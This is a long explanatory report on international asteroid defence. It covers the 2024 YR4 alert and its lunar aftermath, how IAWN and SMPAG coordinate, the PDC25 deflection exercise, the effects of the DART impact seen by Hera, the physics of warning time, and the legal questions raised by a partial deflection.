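SMPAG agreed in a video conference on 31 January that it was too early to act, and repeated that judgment at its meeting in Vienna on 5 and 6 February. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) gives the threshold as an impact probability above 1% and a size above 50 metres, and adds that the group would monitor the threat and any new information about size. The asteroid was estimated to be 40 to 90 metres across, so it was unclear whether it met the size threshold.

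On a plain reading of the written criteria, SMPAG should have started planning mission options. The possible impact was less than eight years away and its probability was above 1%. Nobody could yet measure the asteroid's diameter, so the brightness limit applied, and 2024 YR4 had an absolute magnitude of about 23.9, roughly two magnitudes brighter than the limit of 26. In practice, SMPAG treated the threshold as a reason to meet and consider the facts.

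Waiting was still defensible, because two or three more weeks of observations were likely to settle the matter. SMPAG's members had also been meeting every week since the previous August to plan missions against an imaginary asteroid, so they were in practice. But planning on paper takes few resources, and time was short. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*, Patrick Michel, a planetary scientist on IAWN's steering committee, said a mission to deflect or destroy 2024 YR4 was "not infeasible" but would have left no room for error. SMPAG's chair, Detlef Koschny, said in October 2025 that starting in 2026 would have been extremely challenging, though not necessarily too late.

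At the same October meeting, someone asked Koschny how the real case had differed from an exercise. He said SMPAG never got that far, because the probability had risen just above 1% and stayed there for only a few weeks. But the probability peaked at three times that threshold. The Webb telescope later measured the asteroid at 60 ± 7 metres, so it was probably over 50 metres as well. The alert never tested whether SMPAG's members could agree on a mission while a real impact was possible.

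### How the threat to Earth ended

By the time of the notice, 2024 YR4 was moving away and fading by about a tenth of a magnitude, or 9%, every day. A full Moon lit up the sky from 9 to 15 February, and Micheli and colleagues record no new observations for that week. When the sky darkened again, the asteroid was about six times fainter than at the end of January, too faint for the smaller telescopes.

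On 18 February the chance of impact reached 3.1%, its highest value. Observers then turned to some of the largest telescopes on Earth, including the Very Large Telescope in Chile, the two Gemini telescopes and the Keck Observatory in Hawaii. Their measurements narrowed the asteroid's possible paths until almost none of them hit Earth. The chance fell below 1% on 20 or 21 February and to 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, on 23 February. IAWN waited a few days to confirm the drop and sent the all-clear on 24 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) told governments that the asteroid posed no significant risk of hitting Earth in the next century.

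The alert lasted 26 days from notice to all-clear. At least 63 observatories and instruments contributed more than 500 observations over the whole episode, though Borzych counts only 24 that supplied the most useful position data. He thinks astronomers in earlier decades would have missed such an asteroid or lost it before they could determine its orbit.

### The remaining chance of hitting the Moon

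The observations that ruled out an Earth impact moved the asteroid's most likely path closer to the Moon. They left a 4.3% chance of a lunar impact, higher than the chance of an Earth impact had ever been. Most astronomers assumed they would have to wait until 2028 for more data.

A team then found two dates, 18 and 26 February 2026, when Webb might be able to measure the asteroid's position precisely. Astronomers need nearby stars with well-known positions to do this, and Webb's field of view is so small that it often contains hardly any. On those dates the asteroid would pass in front of enough of these stars and be just bright enough to see. Webb detected it when it was about 40 times fainter than in the last image from the ground, the faintest detection of a near-Earth object so far.

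*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that three groups within the team analysed the images separately and got matching positions. In the images of 26 February, the asteroid was about 22 pixels from where it would have been on a path to the Moon. The new orbit also ruled out a very unlikely Earth impact in 2047 and any other Earth impact for the next 100 years. ESA announced the result to the public in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), and articles that still give a 4% or 4.3% chance of a lunar impact are out of date.

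IAWN had not sent governments a formal notice about a possible lunar impact, although the 4.3% probability was well above its threshold for Earth impacts. On 25 and 26 February 2026, while Webb was making the last of these observations, IAWN's steering committee decided that lunar impacts need no such notice. It made an exception for impacts that endanger people, for which notification might "rise to a higher level", but IAWN (2026) does not define that level.

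The decision fits the reasoning of 2017, when SMPAG justified warnings by effects that reach the ground. But debris from a lunar impact could damage satellites around Earth, and the decision leaves out the many countries that depend on satellites but have no asteroid specialists to read IAWN's website. The orbit specialists in Europe and the United States who handled the case have suggested that the centres routinely calculate the chance of lunar impacts, as they do for Earth (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025, *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*). That would make the information regular and public, but it would still not send it to every government.

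### The Apophis alert of 2004

The only comparable case came twenty years earlier, before IAWN and SMPAG existed. NASA announced on 23 December 2004 that Apophis had a 1 in 300 chance of hitting Earth in 2029. The next day the figure was about 1 in 60, and NASA said there was a better than 98% chance that new data would rule out an impact. The probability peaked at 2.7%. On 28 December NASA reported that more observations had ruled out the 2029 impact. A smaller chance of an impact in 2036 remained until 2013.

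Apophis would have met today's thresholds for a warning and for mission planning, but not the one for civil preparedness, because the possible impact was 25 years away and its probability never reached 10%. A notice might have come too late to matter. In 2025 IAWN took two days to issue its notice after the centres agreed, and UNOOSA took another day to send it to governments, even though they had watched the probability rise for a month. In 2004 the threat ended only four days after the 1 in 60 estimate, so at the same pace governments could have received the warning on 27 December and the all-clear on the 28th.

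The two alerts ended differently because archived images of Apophis settled its orbit at once, while during the 2025 alert astronomers found no usable image of 2024 YR4 taken more than two days before its discovery. In both years, the availability of good measurements therefore affected the outcome more than formal coordination did. IAWN's contribution in 2025 was a single official account of the risk, which reached countries that would otherwise have relied on the news.

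### Publicity and the lessons drawn

The asteroid became the most prominent topic for ESA's communications staff, according to IAWN (2025). Interest spread well beyond the countries with large space programmes. In Ecuador, Primicias' *ONU monitorea avance del asteroide 2024 YR4* (2025) noted Google search interest in the asteroid and passed on the UN's account.

It is harder to establish how people understood the numbers. *The Adaptive Communication Framework (ACF) for Extraterrestrial Intelligence Discovery* (2025) cites Apophis as evidence that the public can follow a changing risk if someone explains why the uncertainty is shrinking. That may be right, but the Apophis alert lasted only five days, over Christmas, so it is weak evidence. The 2025 alert lasted longer and drew far more attention, which makes it the better case to study.

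The planetary defence community had been discussing how to word its warnings for a decade. *Communications Guidelines* (Landis and Spahr, 2015) asked for standard, unsensational language and a new hazard scale that did not use probabilities. In 2017, SMPAG discussed draft advice to avoid the word "threat" for anything below 1%, to avoid telling people not to worry, and to end every message with the date of the next update. IAWN's 2025 notice came close to the last point by saying when new information would come. It still led with a percentage, because no scale without probabilities had replaced the existing ones.

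NASA and ESA published their information at the same time, and IAWN asked its members to go through their press offices and not to speak for one another. Some members were unsure whether they could publish the risk corridor, and there was confusion about which data were already public. These were failures of preparation, since anyone could download the observations and calculate a corridor.

The other lessons were mostly technical:

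- Astronomers who study size and composition should hear about an asteroid when it reaches level 1 on the Torino scale. Their work takes longer to organise than position measurements, and they have less time before the object fades. The Minor Planet Center also wants early word so that it can check and correct observations.
- Observers should report how uncertain each position is. The orbit specialists found this extremely valuable in 2025.
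- Someone experienced should check old images before they go into the calculation. A single wrong position from years ago can shift an orbit a long way. An image in which the asteroid fails to appear is even harder to interpret, because it may simply have been too faint that night.

The civil side has had much less practice. The chance of impact never came near 10%, so no government had to decide whether to prepare its population. In February 2026, IAWN's steering committee suggested using an impact probability above 10% in the next exercise, for the Planetary Defense Conference in Montreal in May 2027, to involve emergency services. Staff from UN-SPIDER, a UN programme that helps countries use satellite information in disasters, told the committee that astronomers and emergency services need to agree on common language.

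### The debate over false alarms

When a warning is issued at a 1% chance of impact, the asteroid will miss about 99 times in 100. Each warning takes up telescope time and officials' attention, and may make people less likely to heed the next one. SMPAG had these drawbacks in mind when it called the threshold a compromise.

The usual reply is that warnings are expected to end in an all-clear, which is no sign that anyone made a mistake. If most warnings at 1% ended in impacts, the calculations would be badly wrong. The choice is how many needless warnings to accept for each useful one. Suppose 100 asteroids reach a 1% chance of impact. About one of them will hit. New observations leave the chance unchanged on average, so no more than about ten of the 100 will ever reach 10%. Raising the warning threshold to 10% would therefore cut the needless warnings from about 99 to about nine at most.

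A 10% threshold would delay the warning to governments. Had 2024 YR4 been heading for Earth, the chance of impact might have climbed to 8% by April 2025 and stayed there until the asteroid came back into view in June 2028. Governments would then have had their first official notice four and a half years before the impact instead of nearly eight. Deen and Lam consider 2028 too late to prepare a deflection mission. The story would still have reached the news, because the centres publish their risk lists and 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale at the same 1%, but journalists would have had the number without an official explanation of it.

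For asteroids of this size, a 1% threshold looks reasonable. The orbit specialists told IAWN that an object as large as 2024 YR4 reaches that level about once in 50 years. One impact per 100 warnings would then mean one impact every 5,000 years, which agrees with other estimates for objects of around 50 metres. Sending a diplomatic circular every 50 years is a small burden. As of July 2026, IAWN's website listed only two notices, both about 2024 YR4.

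The 10-metre limit is harder to defend. An object that large hits Earth every 10 to 40 years. If surveys could find all of them years ahead, 100 warnings for each impact would mean two to ten warnings a year, nearly all for objects that would do little damage even if they hit. This has not happened because astronomers have found very few of the smallest asteroids. Borzych expects Rubin and NEO Surveyor to discover about ten times as many objects as present telescopes do, and many of the new ones will fade before anyone can measure them well, so their warnings could stay open for years.

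IAWN could keep the 1% rule but raise the minimum asteroid size for impacts that are still years away. People in the path of a 10-metre asteroid mostly need a few days' notice to stay away from windows, and they could do nothing useful with a warning decades ahead.

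## How space agencies plan a deflection together

After IAWN warns governments about an asteroid, SMPAG works out what spacecraft could do about it. SMPAG has no engineers or spacecraft of its own, so its member agencies do the work, and its rules let each of them opt out.

### SMPAG's terms of reference

Under SMPAG's *Terms of Reference* (2019), any national space agency may join if it could contribute to a deflection campaign. Other government bodies that coordinate and fund space activities may also join, and a country without a space agency can nominate a substitute. IAWN is automatically entitled to a seat. Existing members must agree on each new member, and a member can leave at any time.

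Each member sends one delegate to a steering committee. The delegates confirm a chair by simple majority, normally for two years, and decide everything else by consensus. A member that disagrees can submit its position in writing for SMPAG to record. SMPAG's terms do not define consensus. In UN bodies it usually means that nobody formally objects, so a doubtful government could let a recommendation pass and record its reservations. A single government could still block a recommendation by objecting. This matters less because SMPAG's recommendations are not binding, and agencies that agreed with one another could plan a mission outside the group.

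Each SMPAG member pays for its own work and its delegates' travel, and the agency that hosts a meeting pays for the meeting. UNOOSA, the permanent secretariat since 2016, says SMPAG has no financial implications for the UN budget. Funding for the coordinator of SMPAG's legal working group ran out in August 2024, and because there was no common fund to draw on, the chair was asking members and observers the following February to help pay for the work.

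SMPAG's terms create no legal duty to share information or to cooperate. If SMPAG recommended a mission, the agencies willing to fly it would have to negotiate a separate agreement. SMPAG would send its recommendation directly to the governments that would run and pay for the mission, and ask them to inform COPUOS, through UNOOSA if necessary. A country in the asteroid's path with no space programme would receive IAWN's warning along with everyone else, but it would probably learn about the proposed missions later than those governments, unless SMPAG's steering committee chose to publish them.

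### Rivals in the same group

SMPAG had 20 members in October 2025, after admitting the Spanish Space Agency. Its members include the agencies of the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Pakistan. India's agency is an observer and has said it will join once it finishes its internal procedures.

SMPAG's *Summary of the 23rd Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2024) and the summaries of the next two meetings list who took part.

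| Meeting | Member agencies taking part | United States | China | Russia | Ukraine | Pakistan | India (observer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milan, October 2024 | 11 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Vienna, February 2025 | 14 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Online, October 2025 | 11 | no, sent a recording | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The United States and China took part together only in Vienna, where SMPAG met alongside a COPUOS session and many delegations were already in the city. NASA missed the October 2025 meeting because of the government shutdown, so its absence is weak evidence about relations with China. Russia and Ukraine attended none of the three meetings, and the war is an obvious possible reason. Romania also missed all three, even though it had led the UN effort to declare 2029 an asteroid year, so there may be other reasons for absence.

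Many SMPAG members take a passive role. In October 2025, ten of the 20 members had not named anyone to the legal working group. These included China, Russia and Ukraine, but also Canada, Japan and Spain. China attended the two most recent SMPAG meetings and reported on its activities at the October one. NASA, ESA and the Italian and British agencies did most of the mission design in SMPAG's latest exercise. SMPAG gives rival governments a place to talk about asteroids, but there is little evidence yet that they do the engineering together.

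ESA will chair SMPAG through 2027, by unanimous decision. The group scheduled its 26th meeting for early February 2026 in Vienna, where it expected to adopt new wording on the status of observers, and its 27th for that autumn.

### The first warning about an imaginary asteroid

From August 2024 to May 2025, SMPAG rehearsed its response to an invented asteroid, 2024 PDC25. An international team had written the scenario for the Planetary Defense Conference, which met in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in May 2025.

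On 1 August 2024 IAWN sent a hypothetical notice that the asteroid had a 1.6% chance of hitting Earth on 24 April 2041. It was probably 90 to 160 metres across, but could have been from 50 to 280 metres. The impact could have released between 3 and 720 megatons of energy (NASA, 2025). The scenario then ran in real time for ten weeks. The chance of impact rose to 10% by early October, and the asteroid would be out of view from mid-December until the following August.

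SMPAG's members met online every week. They divided the work into packages led by different agencies, and by February 2025 there were six:

- missions to examine the asteroid
- missions to deflect it
- spacecraft and instruments for examining it
- spacecraft and instruments for deflecting it
- costs
- communication

According to *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios* (Cano, Barbee and colleagues, 2025), the mission planners assumed that a spacecraft making a fast flyby would take at least three years to design, build and launch. One that could fly alongside the asteroid, which engineers call a rendezvous, would take five years, or four if the builders could reuse an earlier design. Only a rendezvous would give a good measurement of the asteroid's mass, which planners need to know how hard to push it.

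They also noted that the early design work on a spacecraft costs much less than building it. By August 2025, when telescopes could see the asteroid again, astronomers would know almost for certain whether it would hit. Governments could therefore start designing at once and wait until then to decide whether to build. If the asteroid was going to miss, they would have spent money only on some studies.

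SMPAG's recommendations of October 2024 followed this reasoning:

- Start designing a flyby mission as soon as possible.
- Consider diverting a spacecraft already in flight to look at the asteroid.
- Start designing a rendezvous mission, whether or not a flyby goes ahead.
- Start designing deflection missions, using kinetic impactors (spacecraft that hit the asteroid at high speed) and ion beams.
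- Simulate in detail whether an impact could break the asteroid apart.

An ion-beam spacecraft would hover near the asteroid and push it with engine exhaust for months or years. Nobody has tried this on an asteroid, according to the *TTX5 reference sheet*, a handout for an American exercise.

This was sensible advice for a 10% chance of impact, because it cost little and kept every useful option open. It also filled a gap in the arrangements for real alerts, since the written criteria set out when SMPAG should begin planning but not how much money a government should risk at a given probability.

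### Thirteen years before impact

The second half began on 16 December 2024 with another invented notice, dated 28 April 2028. In the scenario, the impact was now certain. The organisers assumed that governments had built the flyby spacecraft and launched it in September 2027, and that it had passed 100 km from the asteroid at 8 km per second on 12 April 2028.

The flyby narrowed the estimate of the asteroid's size to between 147 and 155 metres, a twelvefold reduction in uncertainty. The mass was harder to determine, because a spacecraft moving that fast can photograph an asteroid but collect little information about its density. The possible mass still ranged from 2.0 to 7.0 billion kg, a factor of 3.5.

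Tracking the flyby also shortened the risk corridor to a 470 km stretch of Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. NASA's *Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Exercise* (2025) estimated that blast damage would probably reach 100 to 120 km from the impact point and affect about 500,000 people on average. No African space agency had taken part in the three SMPAG meetings, and SMPAG hoped to involve some in the discussion at Stellenbosch.

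Making the asteroid miss Earth meant pushing its path either 7,370 km north or 15,352 km south. These distances add up to far more than Earth's diameter of 12,742 km, mainly because Earth's gravity makes it a larger target, especially for a slow asteroid.

The shorter route, northward, was more dangerous if the deflection fell short, because the impact point would move only part of the way along the route and threaten other people. NASA estimated that the northward route crossed areas of Africa and Europe with 80 to 120 million people. The southward route crossed areas with 15 to 25 million, and much of it lay over the sea.

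The choice of route also limited the choice of spacecraft. A kinetic impactor can push an asteroid only in the direction the collision allows, which in this case was south. Full deflection to the south would take four to seven impactors, plus a rendezvous spacecraft to measure the results. Ion beams would need two or three spacecraft for the northward route and four or five for the southward one. A single spacecraft carrying several nuclear charges could deflect the asteroid either way, and in the previous exercise SMPAG (2023) had recommended developing the nuclear option.

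SMPAG left governments to decide whether to deflect the asteroid north or south, whether a southward deflection should be full or partial, and which method to use. A partial deflection would bring the asteroid down in the Southern Ocean and, with ion beams, would need only two spacecraft. NASA simulated the largest possible asteroid landing in mid-ocean and found that the waves would be too small to do serious damage, but the effect of an impact on or near the Antarctic ice was uncertain.

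NASA asked the conference audience whether it mattered most to put as few people as possible at risk, to move the asteroid the shorter distance, or to use a method that had already worked in space. The shorter distance favours a northward push. The other two favour a southward push, which would use kinetic impactors, the only method anyone has tested on an asteroid. The case for going south is fairly strong, provided enough impactors could reach the asteroid in time. But it would put people in southern Africa at some risk to save people further north, and engineers have no special authority to make that decision.

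### What the agencies learned

The practical lessons were modest. Several teams often calculated the same mission independently, then checked one another's results using a shared online folder with a common template. Some remaining differences came from slightly different assumptions. SMPAG also decided to involve the coordinator of its legal group in future exercises from the beginning.

The exercise also produced results faster than SMPAG's ordinary work plan. The plan has 11 items, each assigned to one or more agencies, on subjects such as mission types, targeting criteria and what happens if a deflection fails. By October 2025 only the item on thresholds was complete. Britain had nothing new to report on mission types, and ESA was waiting for a new staff member to take up the item on matching threats to missions. SMPAG concluded that the exercises now superseded the plan and should continue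 without a break. Volunteers with other jobs probably work better with a conference deadline than on an open-ended report.

Some gaps remained:

- Few agencies did the detailed work. Italy asked more members to help design the flyby spacecraft.
- In October 2024 SMPAG left cost estimates to the individual agencies, so its first recommendations came without a price.
- Some officials did not know what SMPAG was for. NASA's *PD TTX5*, a report on an American exercise in 2024, found that not every participant fully understood the group's role.

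The organisers also left out the hardest part of a real response, which is getting governments to act. Almost four years passed in the scenario between the two halves of the exercise, and they assumed that governments had followed nearly all the advice in that time. This included paying for the flyby spacecraft and deciding in September 2026 to build the rendezvous and deflection spacecraft, while the asteroid's mass was still highly uncertain. In reality, several governments would have had to agree on who built what and get the money from their legislatures. The exercise showed that agencies can plan together, but it provided no evidence on whether governments would act on the plan.

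If SMPAG had applied the same timescale assumptions to 2024 YR4, the asteroid that prompted the real alert of early 2025, a flyby spacecraft could have launched in early 2028. A rendezvous spacecraft could have launched in 2029 at the earliest, less than four years before the possible impact.

SMPAG has agreed to take part in the exercise at the 2027 conference, which McGill University is hosting in Montreal. Before then, the Italian Space Agency is leading another round of practice in sharing data and communicating between agencies. If the exercise starts above a 10% chance of impact, as IAWN has suggested, the agencies will have to deal with civil preparedness and mission planning at the same time, which the 2025 scenario mostly kept separate.

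### Several spacecraft at Apophis

The asteroid Apophis will pass Earth safely in April 2029, which gives SMPAG a real coordination problem with a fixed date. By October 2024, several agencies had plans for the pass. ESA was preparing a mission called Ramses. Italy, France and NASA planned to provide equipment for it, and Japan and India were considering or planning contributions. NASA meant to send OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft from an earlier asteroid mission, to study how the encounter with Earth had changed Apophis. NASA also wanted to send the Janus spacecraft there before the flyby, and France was discussing another flyby mission with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

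If all of these go ahead, several spacecraft will be working near the asteroid while many telescopes on Earth observe it. Their radio signals could interfere with one another, and one spacecraft's manoeuvres could spoil another's measurements. SMPAG agreed in February 2025 that a working group on the Apophis missions would be useful. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, drafted the group's terms.

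Gerhard Kminek coordinates the group, which planned to first meet in late November 2025. The group was to look first at interference between spacecraft and observations from the ground, and then at radio communications, operations close to the asteroid, data archives and joint messages to the public. Its report was due at SMPAG's meeting in autumn 2026.

A real deflection would involve a similar arrangement. In the 2024 PDC25 plan, a rendezvous spacecraft must watch a series of impactors arrive, and different agencies might own them. Apophis will let the agencies practise sharing an asteroid when the worst outcome is lost data. But nobody will try to move it, so the working group will get no practice in timing impacts or deciding whether to launch another impactor.

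### What DART did to Dimorphos

Nearly everything planners know about deflecting an asteroid with a spacecraft comes from one test. On 26 September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) struck Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026) gives the spacecraft's mass as 500 kg and its speed as about 6.1 km per second. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes.

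Choosing a moon made the result easy to measure. A speed change of a few millimetres per second takes a long time to show up in an orbit around the Sun, but telescopes could detect it quickly in an orbit that repeats twice a day.

The size of the push follows from the period. When a body on a nearly circular orbit changes speed along its path, its period changes by three times as much in percentage terms:

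$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx 3\,\frac{\Delta v}{v}$$

DART cut Dimorphos's orbital period by 33 minutes out of 715, or 4.6%, so its speed changed by about 1.5%. Dimorphos was moving at about 17 cm per second, on an orbit about 1.2 km from the centre of Didymos, so the change in speed was about 2.7 mm per second.

The spacecraft alone cannot account for so large a change. Dimorphos would have a mass of about 4.3 billion kg if its density were 2,400 kg per cubic metre. If it had simply absorbed DART, its speed would have changed by

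$$\frac{500 \times 6{,}100}{4.3 \times 10^9} \approx 0.0007\ \text{m/s}$$

or 0.7 mm per second. The rest of the push came from debris. The collision threw rock back in the direction DART had come from, and the recoil pushed Dimorphos the other way, as exhaust pushes a rocket. Specialists call the ratio of the total push to the spacecraft's own momentum beta. Here it was probably between three and four.

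That estimate of beta depends on the mass of Dimorphos, which nobody has measured directly. Simulations in the Hera mission's *Physical properties of asteroid Dimorphos as derived from the DART impact* suggested that its density is below about 2,400 kg per cubic metre. At 1,600, the same calculation gives a beta of about 2.6. It is therefore uncertain how much of the well-established speed change came from debris.

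Beta matters for planning because an asteroid that throws off little debris might move only a third as far as Dimorphos did for the same impact, and one that throws off a lot might break apart. The planners for 2024 PDC25 had to allow for both possibilities and for an uncertain mass. They proposed a first batch of impactors light enough not to shatter the weakest possible asteroid, then a second batch once the rendezvous spacecraft had measured the mass.

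The debris also pushed Dimorphos sideways. NASASpaceflight's *Hera observes asteroids as DART reveals more about its destination* (2025) describes a study of images from LICIACube, a small Italian spacecraft that DART had released before the collision. The researchers found boulders leaving at high speed and calculated that the boulders had probably tilted Dimorphos's orbit. A planner who needs to move an asteroid in a particular direction cannot assume that all the recoil will push it that way.

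### Why warning time matters so much

A common rule of thumb is that moving an asteroid by one Earth radius takes a speed change of about 7 cm per second divided by the number of years between the push and the predicted impact. The rule follows from the same factor of three. An asteroid that speeds up slightly moves to a larger orbit and takes longer to complete each lap, so it falls further behind its old position every year. After a time $t$ it is about $3\,\Delta v\,t$ from where it would have been. Setting this equal to Earth's radius $R$ gives

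$$\Delta v \approx \frac{R}{3t} = \frac{6{,}378\ \text{km}}{3 \times 31.6\ \text{million seconds}} \approx 6.7\ \text{cm/s}$$

for one year, and a tenth of that for ten years. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by 2.7 mm per second. For an asteroid of the same mass on its own orbit around the Sun, if each impact gives an equal push, the numbers are as follows.

| Years between the push and the predicted impact on Earth | Speed change needed | DART-sized impacts |
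| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3.5 mm/s | 2 |
| 10 | 7 mm/s | 3 |
| 5 | 14 mm/s | 6 |
| 2 | 35 mm/s | 13 |
| 1 | 70 mm/s | 26 |

The table counts time from when the spacecraft hits the asteroid, so it makes short warnings look more manageable than they are. If astronomers give ten years' warning, the agencies take five years to build the spacecraft, and the flight lasts one, only four years remain for the push to take effect, and the number of impacts needed rises from three to seven. With one year's warning, nobody could build even one suitable spacecraft in time, let alone the 26 needed.

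The number of impacts needed rises even more steeply with the asteroid's size. An asteroid as large as Apophis has about 15 times the volume of Dimorphos, so deflecting it would take about 40 DART-sized impacts even ten years ahead. A heavier or faster spacecraft would reduce the number of impacts, as long as the asteroid held together.

Each spacecraft can push an asteroid only so hard, because too strong an impact may break it into pieces that are still heading for Earth. The SMPAG planners kept the change in speed from each impact below 10% of the asteroid's escape speed, the speed at which loose material leaves its surface permanently, and in some calculations below 4%. They considered deliberate destruction reliable only above ten times the escape speed. A rocky asteroid 150 metres across has an escape speed of about 8 cm per second, so each impact could change its speed by at most about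 8 mm per second, or 3 mm per second under the stricter limit. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 3% of that asteroid's escape speed.

These limits allow a test of the rule of thumb against the exercise. A southward deflection of 15,352 km is 2.4 Earth radii. The best date for the push was October 2032, eight and a half years before the impact, so the rule gives a speed change of about 2 cm per second. At 3 to 8 mm per second from each impactor, that would take three to seven impactors. Cano and colleagues arrived at four to seven. The agreement is good for such a simple rule, particularly since any impactors arriving after 2032 would have less effect.

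The rule is still only approximate. It assumes a nearly circular orbit, whereas a push on an elongated orbit works best when the asteroid is closest to the Sun. It also leaves out Earth's gravity. A deflection of one Earth radius is enough only if the asteroid is heading for the middle of the planet or a spacecraft can push it towards the nearer edge. A kinetic impactor that can push in only one direction may have to move the asteroid across the whole width of Earth.

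### What Hera found

ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Didymos and Dimorphos in the autumn of 2026, four years after the impact. Telescopes had already measured how Dimorphos's orbit changed, but nobody yet knew what the impact had done to the asteroid itself. The Hera team presented its first results in Berlin on 25 November.

According to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), the side of Dimorphos that DART hit is now flat, with a crater the size of a sports stadium spanning the asteroid's whole width. The rest of the surface looks much as it did in DART's pictures. Dimorphos is tumbling in its orbit, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are circling the pair of asteroids.

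Patrick Michel, who leads Hera's science team, said that scientists had argued over whether they would find a crater, a new shape or no change, and had found all three. The simulations of Dimorphos's density had predicted that the impact deformed the whole asteroid and renewed its surface, so Hera might find no clear crater. They seem to have been right that the asteroid changed shape but wrong about how far the deformation spread. These conclusions are provisional because Dimorphos is only about 50 pixels wide in the first images, at about three metres per pixel.

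The boulders could affect plans for hitting an asteroid several times. The SMPAG planners intended to leave enough time between impactors for the debris to clear, so that the next spacecraft could reach the surface and the rendezvous spacecraft could measure the previous push. At Dimorphos, many boulders are still there four years later, assuming that most of them came from the impact. Four years is a long wait when the whole deflection has to take place within a decade. Debris would probably clear faster around a single asteroid, since Didymos has far more gravity to hold it than Dimorphos has alone. Hera's team should learn more soon, because it has to track the boulders to keep its spacecraft safe.

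If the first impact sets an irregular asteroid tumbling, the next spacecraft may strike at an angle the planners did not choose, and the recoil will go in a different direction. The effect would depend on the asteroid's shape, and nobody has tried hitting an asteroid a second time.

Hera's most important remaining measurement is the mass of Dimorphos, which would let the team work out how much of the push came from debris, and therefore beta. ESA lists as an open question why the deflection was so much larger than simulations had forecast. The team also has to measure the crater and the asteroid's present shape, and find out what is inside the asteroid.

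Stahl (2026), in *Hera's first close-up images of Didymos and Dimorphos*, expects Hera's work to take several months. Hera is due to move from its present distance of 25 to 30 km to about 13 km in December. In January 2027 it will release two shoebox-sized spacecraft. Juventas will use radar to look inside the asteroid, and Milani will study its minerals and dust. Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that both should land on Dimorphos when their work ends.

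Germany paid about 130 million euros for Hera, or 37% of the cost, which puts the total at about 350 million. NASA paid for DART, and Japan supplied one of Hera's cameras. Under SMPAG's terms, a real deflection is expected to work in much the same way, with each government paying for its own part and the agencies making sure the parts work together. The arrangement worked, but the first close look at the result came four years after DART's impact. In the 2024 PDC25 plan, the spacecraft that measures the result is already at the asteroid about four months before the first impactor arrives.

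Hera's measurements will apply best to asteroids like Dimorphos, which is probably a pile of loose rubble. A solid rock of the same size might throw off less debris and move less. The planners for the hypothetical asteroid 2024 PDC25 could not tell from their simulated flyby how the asteroid would respond to a collision, so they wanted a rendezvous spacecraft in place before the first impact.

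## Who may decide to act, and how deflection could be misused

No international body has the job of approving, ordering or stopping a deflection mission that SMPAG recommends. SMPAG and COPUOS can discuss a mission but cannot authorise one. An agency would not need SMPAG's permission to crash a spacecraft into an asteroid, and even a member could go ahead if every other member objected.

Under international law, a company that wanted to deflect an asteroid would need permission only from its own government. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basic agreement on what countries may do in space, makes each government responsible for its country's space activities and requires it to authorise and supervise those of private companies.

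In 2016, Drube and Harris asked in *Legal Issues in Planetary Defense*, a briefing for SMPAG members, at what level of the UN national representatives could authorise a deflection, and whether a country needed authorisation to defend itself. SMPAG set up a legal working group that year, which finished its report in April 2020. The summary that SMPAG (2021) sent to COPUOS is the nearest thing to an official answer. It binds no government, because the group's experts wrote in a personal capacity. They called several of their conclusions "tentative and debatable" because there was no practice to draw on.

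The group has since become less ad hoc, but it has gained no power. Under terms SMPAG adopted in 2023, SMPAG proposes the group's questions and decides what to do with the answers.

### Duties to warn and to help

The legal group found that a state has a right and a duty to try to protect its own people within its means, but no duty to help other states in any particular way. A country without a space programme therefore cannot demand a deflection from a country that has one.

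Lawyers disagree about whether a state must even pass on a warning. The legal group thought some sharing was obligatory, partly because the Outer Space Treaty tells states to publish the results of their space activities as far as is "feasible and practicable". The group also relied on a 1949 case in which the International Court of Justice held that a state should have told foreign ships about a minefield in its waters. Johnson (2025), in *Security, policy, and legal challenges of planetary defense*, is not convinced, because the treaty's publication rule covers activities in outer space, while most asteroid searches use telescopes on the ground, and because the minefield was man-made and in the state's own waters. Johnson's argument is stronger, but the disagreement has little practical effect while the observations are public.

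A government that gives a careful warning in good faith owes nothing if the asteroid misses, even if other countries have spent money preparing. The legal group's only caveat was that people might still sue in national courts. A government that knowingly spread false information could face a claim for compensation.

### A push that fails halfway

As in SMPAG's exercise, a deflection that falls short can move the impact point to another country. Suppose an asteroid is heading straight for Quito, the capital of Ecuador, and the planners push it east. Seen from the asteroid, Earth is a disc with Quito in the middle, so the asteroid has to move one Earth radius, 6,378 km, to clear the edge. If it moves a smaller distance $d$, it comes down at an angle $\theta$ around the globe from Quito, where

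$$\sin\theta = \frac{d}{6{,}378\ \text{km}}$$

The plan calls for four kinetic impactors, and two of them fail. The asteroid has moved 3,189 km, so $\sin\theta$ is 0.5 and $\theta$ is 30 degrees, or about 3,340 km along the ground. The impact point is then close to Belém in Brazil, another city of more than a million people.

| Share of the push achieved | Distance the impact point moves | Where the asteroid comes down |
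| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 km | Quito |
| 10% | 640 km | southern Colombia |
| 50% | 3,340 km | near Belém, Brazil |
| 75% | 5,410 km | mid-Atlantic |
| 90% | 7,140 km | Atlantic, south of Sierra Leone |
| just under 100% | 10,000 km | Gabon, at a grazing angle |

The calculation leaves out Earth's gravity and rotation, which would change the impact locations but not the pattern. The impact point also moves faster as the push nears completion, shifting 2,900 km during the last tenth of the push.

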